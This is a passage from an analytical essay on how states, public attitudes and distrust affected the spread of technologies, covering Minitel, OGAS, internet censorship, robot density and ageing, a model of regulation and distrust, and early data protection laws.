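A state monopoly can also speed up a technology. Fletcher's *Videotex, the Internet, and Innovation in France and the United States* reports that around 1970 about 15% of French homes had a telephone, compared with 87% of American ones. The French state owned the network and paid for a rapid expansion, and by 1989 the figure was 95%. According to the OECD's *L'expérience française du Minitel* (1998), the telephone administration launched a national online service in 1983, which people reached through a small terminal called the Minitel. By 1991 it had given away five million terminals. In 1989, 38.2% of the population had one at home or at work and could choose from more than 12,000 services. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something by Minitel, while 800,000 American households bought something over the internet.

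Minitel combined private enterprise with state control. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* explains that private firms could run services on their own machines, whereas in Britain and Germany one organisation controlled both the network and the servers. But all French traffic passed through the central network, and the state had to approve each service's computer. The operator charged users through their phone bills and kept about a third of the revenue. Because of lobbying by publishers, only they could use this billing system at first, so some entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify.

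Fletcher connects Minitel with *dirigisme*, a French tradition of state-led economic projects that she traces to Louis XIV. The tradition may explain why officials thought of Minitel, but the public did not simply defer to them. In late 1984, engineers added a feature that stored the last page a user had visited. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, people returned some 3,000 terminals, and the ministry soon dropped the feature.

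The American state was also involved. It paid for the internet's predecessor through the Pentagon, and the terms of the 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T barred its regional successors from offering online services until 1991. Fletcher thinks this ban killed the American equivalent of Minitel.

### Did Minitel delay the internet?

Some French officials protected Minitel from the internet. Schafer's *From far away to a click away* describes how a researcher put train times on a free website in the mid-1990s, and the national railway, which earned money from its Minitel timetable, had the site shut down. When several French embassies set up websites in 1995, the Ministry of the Interior closed them. One civil servant recalled the reason as "the United States have the Internet, France has the Minitel". In 1994 the government asked for a report on the "information highway" from Gérard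 Théry, who had promoted Minitel as head of the telephone administration. He observed that the internet's services earned a twelfth of what Minitel's did, and doubted that the internet could become the global network.

The adoption figures are less clear evidence that Minitel delayed the internet in France. According to Milner, 14% of French people used the internet in 2000, compared with a little under 30% in Germany and Japan and more than 40% in Sweden and the United States. Germany is the most useful comparison because it had a similar income and a state telephone monopoly for most of the 1990s, but its own online system was never nearly as popular as Minitel. *Technological national learning in France* attributes the delay to France's early lead in electronic commerce rather than to France Télécom's monopoly, and the comparison with Germany supports this. But Spain was also at 14%, without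 an online system on anything like Minitel's scale. Spain was poorer than France, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that a country could be that far behind without Minitel.

If Minitel delayed internet use in France, it most likely did so by reducing demand for home computers. People could bank and buy train tickets on a Minitel terminal but could not view the web, so a household content with its free terminal had less reason to buy a computer. The OECD reports that home computers spread slowly in France. It also reports that Minitel users resembled internet users in social background and that people who used computers at work were more likely to use Minitel at home. The heaviest Minitel users may therefore have been among the first French people on the web. Data on individual households could show whether those with a terminal went online earlier or later than similar households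 without one.

Minitel probably delayed internet adoption in France by a few years but did not permanently lower it. In August 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, asked France Télécom to help move Minitel services to the internet, and by 2000 the state had about 600 websites. By 2010, 77% of French people and 82% of Germans used the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

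### OGAS

Soviet planners wanted a national computer network but could not agree on who should run it, as the media historian Benjamin Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, argued for a network that would collect data from factories and help plan the economy. The project, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, was to use telephone lines to link a main centre in Moscow with up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals.

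In October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. The finance minister opposed it, largely because the rival Central Statistical Administration stood to gain control of the network. The Politburo approved only a weaker scheme, and ministries built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. Accounts of the meeting depend heavily on Glushkov, who had reason to blame his opponents. Still, rivalry is a plausible obstacle, because a shared network, unlike the Soviet electricity plan of 1920, would have let one ministry see another's figures.

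OGAS was a tool for planners, and ordinary citizens would not have used it to talk to one another. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about fear of free speech and no evidence about popular attitudes. It does show that a government can have nearly unlimited legal power over a network and still fail to build one.

### China and Saudi Arabia

Chinese leaders believed economic growth required the internet, but they also ruled by suppressing organised opposition. Milner describes several forms of control they had developed by the early 2000s. Internet providers had to install equipment that blocked banned addresses, and from 2002 they had to sign a pledge of "self-discipline" or risk losing access. The magazine *Wired* reported that 30,000 police monitored messages. When Jonathan Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman tested about 200,000 websites in 2002, they found nearly 19,000 blocked.

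These controls did not prevent mass use. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that counts users, reported 22.5 million users at the end of 2000, under 2% of the population, and 1.108 billion, or 78.6%, at the end of 2024. Milner expected blocked content to reduce demand for the internet. This effect was probably weak in China because most people wanted Chinese-language news, shops and games, which domestic firms could supply. But Chinese incomes rose several times over in the same period, so use might have grown even faster without censorship.

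The Saudi government first slowed the spread of the internet and then expanded it. Less than 1% of Saudis were online in 2000, although the country was rich. The monarchy had postponed public access until its censorship system was ready, according to an article on the political science site Good Authority, and all traffic passed through one government gateway. The share of Saudis online later rose above 60%.

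### Estimates of the effect of democracy

Milner tested whether autocracies in general held the internet back, using data from roughly 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. The table shows her averages for 2000. A host is a computer with its own internet address, such as a web server.

| Countries | Users in democracies | Users in autocracies | Hosts per 10,000 people in democracies | Hosts per 10,000 people in autocracies |
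|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 2% | 211 | 10 |
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% | No democratic advantage | No democratic advantage |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% | 45 | 3 |
| High income | Nearly 30% | 17% | 602 | 143 |

Because democracies are richer on average, she also ran a regression that allowed for income, population, urbanisation and the spread of the internet elsewhere. In simplified form:

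log of expected users per 10,000 people = country term + β × democracy score + other factors

The democracy score runs from −10 to 10, and β was about 0.032. Since e^0.032 is about 1.03, each extra point was associated with about 3% more users in the following year. Moving across the whole scale multiplies expected users by e^0.64, or about 1.9. This effect is large, but much smaller than the sixfold gap between democracies and autocracies in the table.

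The country term is meant to remove permanent differences between countries, so that the estimate depends on what happened when a country became more or less democratic. Paul Allison and Richard Waterman showed in 2002 that this type of model does not fully remove them, so stable traits such as schooling or trust could still affect the result. Countries that became more democratic in the 1990s often opened their economies at the same time, which makes the two changes hard to separate.

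Mauro Guillén and Sandra Suárez (2005), in *Explaining the Global Digital Divide*, studied 118 countries from 1997 to 2001 and also found more internet use in democracies, as well as in countries that had privatised telecommunications and allowed competition. Milner, by contrast, found that privatisation went with slightly fewer users and had no clear effect on hosts. One possible reason is that privatisation alone can replace a state monopoly with a private one, which has just as much reason to charge high prices. The case for competition is therefore stronger than the case for privatisation alone.

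Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, ran a separate regression for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies led in internet diffusion at first, but autocracies caught up, and by 2013 there was no significant difference between them. Monarchies were even ahead of democracies.

Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, compared autocracies between 1993 and 2010. They used a government's press censorship score, from 0 to 100, to measure how much it worried about public opinion. Ten more points of censorship predicted internet use about 0.3 percentage points higher a year later, and average use was about 5%. Because each year's use builds on the last, their equation implies that a lasting ten-point difference would add about four percentage points after ten years.

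They also tested the reverse explanation and found that internet use did not predict later censorship. Their result fits the idea that some rulers expanded the internet because it helped them watch opponents and spread propaganda. But a government could also expand the internet for economic growth and censor the press for security, without either decision causing the other.

### How the effect of democracy could fade

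A delay alone would produce an effect that later disappears, even if no government changed its policy. If an autocracy followed four years behind a democracy on the earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, the gap between them would be about 1 percentage point in year 2. In year 10, 40% of people would be online in the democracy and 10% in the autocracy, a gap of 30 points. By year 20 the gap would be 3 points. Milner's data end in 2001, when most countries were still on the lower part of the curve, and Stier's continue until many were near the top.

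Governments' incentives also changed as filtering improved and the economic cost of staying offline rose with the growth of online trade. Rød and Weidmann found no sign that internet use made autocracies more likely to become democratic, so by 2010 rulers had less reason to fear the internet than they might have had in 1995.

According to Global Policy's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, many undemocratic governments at first avoided internet restrictions that might deter investors, and tightened control later. In those countries, poverty or expensive telephone lines may explain low internet use in the 1990s better than their governments' fear of dissent.

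### Slowing, steering and speeding up

A government that wants to control communication can thus slow a technology's spread, speed it up, or steer the technology towards certain uses. Counting users is not enough to distinguish these effects, because a censored network can have as many users as a free one.

| Effect | Evidence that would support it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Use is lower than income and telephone lines predict, and jumps when prices fall or a ban ends | Jordan around 2000 |
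| Steering | Total use is normal, but people use few foreign services and private citizens run few sites | China |
| Speeding up | Use is higher than income predicts soon after the state pays for equipment or lines | Minitel in the 1980s |

Milner's figures for hosts suggest that autocracies had begun steering internet use by 2000. Rich democracies had about 1.8 times as many users per head as rich autocracies but 4.2 times as many hosts. In middle-income countries, democracies had 3 times as many users and 15 times as many hosts. People in autocracies were therefore further behind in running sites than in visiting them. The evidence is rough because Milner assigned hosts to countries by the ending of their addresses, so a local firm with a ".com" site was not counted in its own country.

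A good test must also consider timing, because governments change course, as the Saudi monarchy did. If internet use in a country starts to grow faster just after the government installs filters, and neighbours with similar incomes show no such change, the government was probably delaying the internet's spread until it could control it. If growth speeds up across the whole region at the same time, cheaper equipment is a better explanation.

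Public attitudes matter most where voters can punish a government for ignoring them. In the late 1990s a few conservative members of the Turkish parliament proposed a closed national network like one the Chinese authorities were developing. The proposal had little public support, and the government refused to pursue it. A government that faces no competitive elections can build such a network whatever its citizens think, so the early gap between democracies and autocracies is better evidence about institutions than about national technology cultures.

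## Attitudes to automation and the machines actually installed

An employer does not need voters' approval to install a robot, so attitudes to automation should affect the decision mainly through the firm's own workers. Workers who could lose their jobs or status have less reason to resist if the employer retrains or compensates them. Their resistance matters only if they can block or delay the change through a union, a strike or a works council (an elected body representing staff). Rothenhäusler (2013), in *Die Debatte um die Technikfeindlichkeit in der BRD in den 1980er Jahren*, reports the historian Rolf Peter Sieferle's view that nineteenth-century machine-breakers feared losing social status and had no particular dislike of machinery.

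Compensating a displaced worker costs an employer much less when staff are scarce. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and does the work of someone who costs $40,000 a year. Ignoring installation and upkeep, it pays for itself in 18 months. If the firm also spends $20,000 retraining the worker for a post it would otherwise have had to hire someone for, the robot pays for itself in two years and is still a good purchase. But if the firm has no other post and must keep paying the worker, the robot saves it nothing.

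Unions can obstruct new machines, but they also raise wages, which makes machines pay off sooner. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared 60 countries and found that those with more union bargaining and stronger job protection installed more robots, presumably because labour cost more there. Under German law, works councils have been able since 1972 to insist on a compensation plan when a major change harms staff, but they cannot forbid the change.

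### Japan and friendly robots

Japan is the usual example of a country that took to robots for cultural reasons. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) sets out the argument before testing it. In Shinto, Japan's original religion, spirits can inhabit objects, so a robot might have one. Buddhism and neo-Confucianism draw no sharp line between mind and matter. In the Bible, by contrast, God makes humans in his own image, so building a humanlike machine can look like usurping his role. Popular fiction differs in a similar way. Astro Boy, the hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics, is a robot who fights crime, while the robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", revolt against people.

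This argument mostly concerns robots that resemble people. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* defines an industrial robot as an automated, reprogrammable machine that can move in three or more directions. Most look like an arm bolted to the floor, and religious teachings barely address such machines. South Korea also weakens the religious explanation, because it has no Shinto tradition and more Christians than Buddhists, yet nearly three times as many robots per factory worker as Japan. When MacDorman and his colleagues interviewed Japanese robotics researchers, many mentioned Shinto, but none admitted to believing in spirits.

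MacDorman and colleagues compared attitudes to robots among 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. Japanese men also felt slightly warmer towards robots, by about half a point on an 11-point scale. These figures are for men because 95% of the Osaka respondents were male.

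In case people gave the answers their society expects, the researchers also used an implicit association test. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans, and pleasant and unpleasant words. People who associate humans with pleasantness respond faster when the two share a key. Both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and to the same degree. Americans associated robots with weapons somewhat more strongly than the Japanese did. The test doesn't reveal what participants really thought, because people can pick up associations from films without believing them.

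Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 statements about robots from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. On interacting with robots, Americans averaged 1.5, Japanese 1.8 and Germans 2.1. The researchers concluded that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, but the gap between Japan and the United States was not statistically significant, and the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans. The difference between Japan and Germany is also doubtful because of how participants were recruited. About half the sample came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, who liked robots more than the other participants did. Community members made up 60% of the Japanese participants but only 38%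 of the Germans.

More recently, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) compared Japan with the Netherlands in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*. Japanese participants reported more positive attitudes to robots than Dutch participants did, but the study found no difference on the implicit measure.

The best evidence that the Japanese are more favourable comes from a nationally representative survey that asked a question much closer to factory work. Pew Research Center's *Public Views About Science in Japan* reports that 68% of Japanese adults said in 2019–20 that using robots to automate jobs had mostly been good for society, compared with a median of 48% across the 20 places surveyed. Japanese factories had filled with robots decades earlier, however, so the attitude could be a result of automation. MacDorman and colleagues report that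 Japanese companies usually retrained the workers whom robots replaced, while American companies more often dismissed them, which gives Japanese workers' families more reason to think well of robots.

MacDorman and colleagues think that practical conditions explain Japan's robots better than warm feelings toward robots do. Lifetime employment gave large firms a reason to retrain engineers. Science and engineering accounted for 64% of Japanese bachelor's degrees, compared with about a third of American ones. Japan also kept more of its manufacturing than most rich countries, and some of its planners preferred robots to foreign workers as carers for the elderly. So if culture mattered, attitudes to immigration may have mattered more than attitudes to machines.

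### Robots per worker

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, compiles the standard measure, robot density, which is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*, an IFR release of April 2026, gives 2024 figures of 1,220 for South Korea, 818 for Singapore, 449 for Germany and 446 for Japan. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 267 for Western Europe, 204 for North America and 131 for Asia.

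These rankings depend partly on how statisticians count. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third for 2023. A year later Germany was third and Japan fourth, although China still had more robots than any other country. Demaitre reports that new official data had greatly changed the Chinese figure. Chinese factories are unlikely to have scrapped their robots within a year, so the revision probably concerned the number of employees.

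Japan's early lead is partly a matter of definition too. MacDorman and colleagues cite a report that in 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States. But until that year the IFR's count for Japan included dedicated machinery, which does one fixed job. By 2014, Japan had 13.8 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States 8.4, a ratio of about 1.6. Germany had 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. (These figures are lower than the IFR's partly because industrial workers include those in mining, construction and utilities.)

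Wages also affect the comparison. A $60,000 robot that replaces one worker pays for itself in 18 months where the worker costs $40,000 a year, but takes six years where the worker costs $10,000. A high-wage country should therefore have more robots even if its people have no special liking for them. To adjust for this, analysts estimate the robot density expected at a country's manufacturing wages and divide the actual density by it. Suppose the expected density is 300 robots per 10,000 employees at wages of $40,000 and 50 at wages of $10,000. A high-wage country with a density of 360 then has 1.2 times the expected number, while a low-wage country with a density of 100 has twice the expected number and is the keener adopter.

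The adjusted figure still does not measure attitudes, because it also depends on subsidies and on what a country makes. Car and electronics factories can use many more robots than food or clothing factories. Wages may also be high because workers are scarce, in which case the adjustment hides one of the main reasons for buying robots.

### Ageing and the shortage of production workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this shortage comes largely from ageing. People between 21 and 55 do most manual production work, so when older people become more numerous relative to this group, production wages rise and machines become more profitable. The economists measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included future years because a robot lasts about 12 years and its buyer should look ahead. In simplified form,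 their equation is:

yearly increase in robots per thousand workers = β × ageing + γ × (other country characteristics) + ε

The other characteristics are a country's region and its initial income, population, schooling and age structure. The increase covers 1993 to 2014, and β was 0.73. The ratio was expected to rise about 0.2 more in Germany than in the United States, which predicts 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year in Germany (0.73 × 0.2), or about three over 21 years. This is half of the gap in adoption between the two countries.

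Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across the 60 countries, a large share for a single factor. The paper's introduction also gives the share as nearly half, which is close to the 48% that ageing and region explain together.

Robots might also affect a country's ageing, by attracting young workers or driving them away. The economists therefore repeated the estimate using only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, and β rose slightly to 0.78. They also tested whether each country added robots faster in the period when it aged faster, 1993–2005 or 2005–14. This removes the effect of every permanent difference between countries, including a lasting national fondness for machines. The estimate was similar but imprecise, at 0.92 with a standard error of 0.48.

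In the study, countries that aged faster also bought more of other automatic equipment, such as automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, but not more computers or manual machine tools. A shortage of manual workers would explain this pattern, because it would raise purchases only of machines that replace them, whereas a general enthusiasm for technology should have raised purchases of computers as well.

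Japan is missing from the sample because the IFR changed how it counted the country's robots, so the figures cannot be compared over time. The results therefore support the ageing explanation for Japan only by analogy with countries such as Germany and South Korea. Ageing, region, income, schooling, the initial number of robots and the size of manufacturing together explain 70% of the variation. Attitudes could explain part of the remaining 30%, and the effect of region would include any attitudes shared across East Asia.

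Ageing also depends partly on national choices, since a country can admit younger workers from abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research on American farms, which adopted mechanical harvesters after the government excluded Mexican seasonal workers. Public opposition to immigration can therefore increase automation even if people have no opinion about robots.

### West Germany and "hostility to technology"

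In West Germany, public approval of technology fell steeply in the decades before the country became one of the heaviest users of robots. The Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked people whether technology was more of a blessing or a curse for humanity. According to Rothenhäusler, 72% chose "blessing" in August 1966 and only 31% in September 1981. Among young people, the share fell from 83% to 23%. Renn recalls in *Akzeptanzforschung* that when the institute asked women in 1968 which profession their dream husband should have, nuclear physicist came first, but eleven years later forester did.

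Politicians, employers and journalists took such figures as evidence of *Technikfeindlichkeit*, or hostility to technology. In 1979 the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that fear could produce a general hostility that would endanger the country's stability. In 1981 the weekly *Die Zeit* compared young Germans to fishing islanders who refuse to get into the boats. Employers' associations and conservative politicians blamed the Greens, the trade unions and the young.

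Most of the people who stopped choosing "blessing" moved to the survey's third answer, "partly one, partly the other", whose share tripled between 1966 and 1987. The share choosing "curse" stayed around a tenth and peaked at 13% in 1981, when more than twice as many people still chose "blessing". Opinion therefore moved from approval to ambivalence, and later surveys with more detailed questions confirmed this. One that TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, commissioned in 1997 found that people's views differed from one technology to another and that there was little evidence of a special German hostility to technology.

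The people who complained about hostility were often not talking about factory machines either. The science minister of Baden-Württemberg, Helmut Engler, cited campaigns against acid rain, water pollution and hormones in veal. Factory automation did worry the unions. In a 1979 poster, the German trade union federation called microprocessors "job killers", but it also insisted that the unions were not machine-breakers and wanted society to control technical progress. In practice, they campaigned for shorter working hours and protection against job losses. Such worries were not new. *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (2015), an article on the earlier debate, describes heated arguments about machines making workers superfluous and cites a union journal of 1964. In 1966, nearly three quarters of West Germans called technology a blessing.

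Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot counts begin in 1993, after the debate, and the evidence that employers kept automating during it is more indirect, such as the unions' complaints. But the later counts are a fairly good test of the warnings about the young. Someone who was 20 in 1981 was 32 in 1993 and 53 in 2014, so the generation that had alarmed *Die Zeit* supplied much of the workforce and management over those years. By 2014 Germany had twice as many robots per industrial worker as the United States. Germans might have installed even more if they had kept the confidence of 1966, but the predicted decline did not happen.

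### Scepticism in richer societies

West Germany's growing ambivalence fits a broader pattern in European surveys from around 1990. John Durant, Martin Bauer and their colleagues found that people in richer, more industrialised countries tended to know more about science but were often more sceptical about its benefits. They suggested that people in industrialising countries see science as a way out of poverty, while people in rich countries take its gains for granted and pay more attention to its drawbacks. Greater knowledge could also make people more selective, approving of medical research but doubting nuclear power.

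Another explanation is that technology gave people more reason to worry. Rothenhäusler cites the sociologist Johannes Weyer, who called the 1980s a decade of catastrophes and connected technology's falling reputation with accidents such as Bhopal (1984) and Chernobyl (1986). But both happened several years after the Allensbach figure had fallen to 31%. Of the best-known accidents, only the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, in 1979, came early enough to contribute.

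Within countries, more educated people are usually more likely to approve of automation. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that 65% of Italians with a college education thought job automation had been good for society, compared with 38% of other Italians. This does not imply that richer countries, which have more graduates, will be more favourable. That inference would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that a pattern among individuals must also hold between countries, or the reverse.

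Outside Europe, richer countries are not reliably more sceptical. In the same survey, 72% of people in Singapore, 69% in South Korea and 65% in Japan said AI had been good for society, compared with 60% in Sweden and 37% in France. Where the European pattern holds, richer countries have both more sceptics and more reason to buy robots, so a comparison that leaves out wages could make scepticism appear to encourage automation.

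### What the attitudes predicted

Singapore, South Korea and Japan are among the four countries with the most robots per worker, and all three have publics that view automation and AI favourably. Someone who knew only the survey results might have picked out these three but would probably have missed Germany, the fourth. They might also have expected Asia as a whole to have more robots per worker than Western Europe, which has twice Asia's density. The surveys cannot show that approval led firms to buy robots, because most of the robots were installed before the surveys took place.

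In Germany, attitudes had a clearer effect on large projects that needed public permission. In 1975 opponents of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in the south-west, occupied the building site, and in 1977 a court stopped construction. Rothenhäusler notes that politicians then had to take likely protests into account when making decisions about technology. Many of the protesters were not hostile to machines in general, and the historian Ulrich Troitzsch pointed out that most of them had no trouble with their hi-fis and video recorders.

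Neighbours can object to a power station, and officials can refuse it a permit. A factory robot mainly affects the people who work there, and they usually bargain over jobs, hours and retraining instead of trying to keep it out. Current fears of losing work to AI may likewise affect the terms on which firms introduce it more than whether they do.

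## How distrust and fear of risk turn into regulation

When a technology needs official permission, as the power station at Wyhl did, public feeling can affect it through the law as well as through private choices. People may distrust whoever would run it, or fear that it could cause harm even if run honestly. Economists have studied distrust more closely than fear of risk. Aghion, Algan and colleagues found in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that governments regulate business more heavily in countries where fewer people trust one another, and they built a model to explain why.

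### A model of distrust and regulation

In the model, families first choose whether to raise their children to be honest. The children can then start businesses, whose profits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A dishonest owner also harms others by more than 1, for example by polluting a river or selling unsafe goods. An honest owner does no harm and earns a tiny bonus, perhaps because partners prefer dealing with honest people.

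Voters then decide whether a business needs a permit. The officials who issue permits come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else. Honest officials cannot tell good applicants from bad ones and refuse them all. Dishonest officials sell permits, and only dishonest applicants pay. Only those who expect a profit above b will pay a bribe of b, and they make up a share of 1 − b of the dishonest applicants. The official's income is therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b is one half. That price keeps out the less profitable half of the dishonest applicants.

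Suppose the harm from each dishonest business is 2 and the bonus for honesty is 0.01. If x is the share of people who are dishonest, average income is:

without permits: 0.5 + 0.01(1 − x) − 2x

with permits: −0.625x²

The second formula is negative because only dishonest owners who meet dishonest officials open businesses. The chance of such a meeting is x², half of these owners pay, and each owner who pays earns 0.75 on average while doing harm of 2.

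| Share of people who are dishonest | Average income without permits | Average income with permits | Voters' choice | Honest person's income under that choice | Dishonest person's income under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0 | No permits | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.31 | −0.01 | No permits | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Permits | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 | Permits | −1.00 | −0.63 |

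In the model, voters prefer permits once more than about 28% of people are dishonest. Below that level, honest people are slightly better off, so families choose honesty until nobody cheats. Above it, dishonest people are better off because they can both buy and sell permits, so families choose dishonesty until everybody cheats. The two stable outcomes are therefore trust with no rules and distrust with heavy rules. A country's outcome depends on what its people expected of one another at the start.

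The bottom row shows why people might want rules from a government they know to be corrupt. When everyone cheats, corrupt permits cut the average loss from 1.50 to 0.63 because they keep half of the businesses out. A complete ban would cut it to zero, so voters want even more control than they have. The economists summarize this view as "Government is bad, but business is worse." By this reasoning, Americans who have little confidence in their government's handling of AI may still want it to regulate the technology.

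The model is deliberately extreme, since no real country consists entirely of honest people or entirely of cheats. It also covers only one kind of rule, a barrier to starting a business that officials apply blindly. Rules that catch cheats, such as the aircraft inspections that WIPO credits with building public trust, could make honesty more rewarding. The model also attributes all harm to dishonesty and leaves out cases such as an honest engineer whose reactor might still fail, so it explains distrust much better than it explains fear of risk.

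### Evidence from surveys and business rules

Aghion and colleagues measured regulation by counting the steps an entrepreneur must complete to open a business legally. Distrust alone accounts for 32% of the variation in this number across 57 countries. After adjusting for income, schooling and population, they found that countries where distrust was ten percentage points higher required about 15% more steps. Distrust accounts for only 11% of the variation in employment law, because Sweden, Norway and Finland combine high trust with rigid job protection.

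The correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries. The economists attribute this to some formerly communist countries that had lifted many controls while distrust was still high, and so had not yet reached either of the model's stable outcomes. That may be right, but it is also a convenient explanation for a failed prediction.

Individuals' survey answers support the model, but the effects are small. Within the same country, people who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale of how much responsibility they wanted the government to take. In formerly communist countries, distrustful people were four percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market one, about twice the effect of being unemployed.

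The evidence that regulation also affects trust comes from the collapse of communism. The model predicts that if a distrustful country suddenly lifts a near-total ban on private business, corruption will rise and trust will fall. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, 81% of households said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in these countries than in the rich countries used for comparison. Distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, which was not statistically significant, but it rose clearly among the young relative to the over-65s. This fits the idea that upbringing responds to new conditions.

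These results concern countries that removed controls, so they are only indirect evidence that heavy rules discourage trust. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) objects that Aghion and colleagues rely purely on correlations across countries in a single period. That objection overlooks the post-communist evidence, but Aghion and colleagues say they could not find a factor that affects either trust or regulation without directly affecting the other. They therefore could not measure how strongly each influences the other.

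### Pinotti's objection

In *Trust and Regulation* (2009), the economist Paolo Pinotti agrees that distrustful people demand more rules, but he thinks that the distrust and the rules both result from how often people exploit others when markets let them, for instance by polluting because a cleaner process costs more. Where people do this often, citizens learn to distrust one another and vote for stricter rules. On this account, their distrust is a fairly accurate judgement of how other people behave.

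Pinotti used this idea to reinterpret a 2002 finding by Simeon Djankov and colleagues that countries with more red tape had more water pollution and larger shadow economies, which they took as a sign that regulation mainly serves officials and established firms. When Pinotti controlled for trust, heavier regulation was associated with less water pollution, and the link with the shadow economy disappeared. In the published version, *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* (2012), he concludes that concern about market failures leads to regulation more than regulation leads to bad outcomes. As a check, he estimated the effect of regulation using only the part that population size predicts, since large countries can spread the fixed cost of making rules over more people. That estimate also linked regulation to less pollution, but it was too imprecise to be significant.

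Pinotti also compared 37,222 people in 32 European countries who had said whether the state should control firms more effectively or give them more freedom. Trusting people had 15% lower odds of wanting more control than distrustful people in the same country. If half of the distrustful wanted more control, about 46% of the trusting would. The difference was larger in eastern Europe, where he expects market failures to do more damage.

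The disagreement matters for forecasts. If distrust is a lasting national attitude, a country with strict rules for one technology will probably write strict rules for the next. If Pinotti is right, demand for rules should fall when companies behave better, and a survey that finds deep distrust of technology firms may mainly reflect what those firms have done. The two accounts are hard to tell apart with these data because the evidence for both comes from the same survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

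### Early data protection laws

Data protection is a better case for studying technology regulation than the number of steps needed to open a business, because several governments responded to the same machine, the computer, between 1970 and 1983.

*National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) dates the earliest of these laws, in the West German state of Hesse, to 7 October 1970. Hesse was setting up computer centres to serve its ministries and municipalities. Legislators worried about citizens' privacy, and also feared that officials with access to the data would gain power over elected representatives. The law therefore gave the state parliament and local councils a right to information from the computer centres. It also created an independent commissioner, whose duties included watching for shifts of power between parliament and the administration. The law did not cover private companies.

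Sweden passed the first national data protection law on 11 May 1973. In *When Computers Became Dangerous*, Ilshammar (2007) counted proposals and questions about computers in the Swedish parliament. Until 1969 most of them treated computers as useful and deserving of more money or faster development, but in 1970 many more were critical. Controversy peaked with the census that autumn, although its questions differed little from those in the 1960 and 1965 censuses.

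By then, the authorities could do much more with the answers. Every resident had an identity number, introduced in 1947, which made it easy to combine files. Anyone could obtain many official records under a principle of public access that dates from 1766, and companies bought personal data from the authorities for advertising. Critics also objected that landlords and caretakers collected the census forms. The Communist Party and other left-wing groups were the first to attack the sale of data, and liberals and conservatives soon joined them. The Data Act required anyone keeping a computerised register of personal data to have a licence from a new Data Inspection Board.

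Sweden does not fit the theory that distrust produces regulation. In the 1990 survey that Aghion and colleagues used, Swedes trusted one another more than people in any other country did. But Swedish critics feared the state and its files more than dishonest strangers, and the survey's question about whether most people can be trusted does not measure that fear. Sweden had also computerised its public administration early, and heavy use of computers probably helped to create the fear. A comparison of countries at one date could therefore make fear of computers look like a cause of their adoption.

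In the United States, Watergate was the immediate trigger for the Privacy Act, which President Ford signed on 31 December 1974, less than five months after President Nixon resigned. Investigators had found that Nixon's staff tried to use tax and police files against his opponents. Americans had also argued since the mid-1960s about a proposed national data centre, which Congress had never funded. The act let people see and correct the records that federal agencies kept on them. The Senate had voted for a permanent privacy commission, but the final law created only a temporary one to study the subject. Citizens who thought an agency had broken the law had to sue it, and private companies did not have these duties.

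On 15 December 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law that the Bundestag had passed unanimously in 1982. Opponents of the census had called for a boycott, and many of them recalled how the Nazi state had used population registers to persecute Jews. Several citizens filed constitutional complaints, as any citizen may, and in April 1983 the court suspended the count two weeks before it was due. The parts of the law it later struck down included a plan to correct local population registers with census answers. The judges derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide how others use their personal data.

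### Did the laws slow the use of computers?

The clearest delay in these cases is the German census, which took place in 1987, four years late and under a new law. A delay to one government project is weak evidence of how quickly German offices bought computers.

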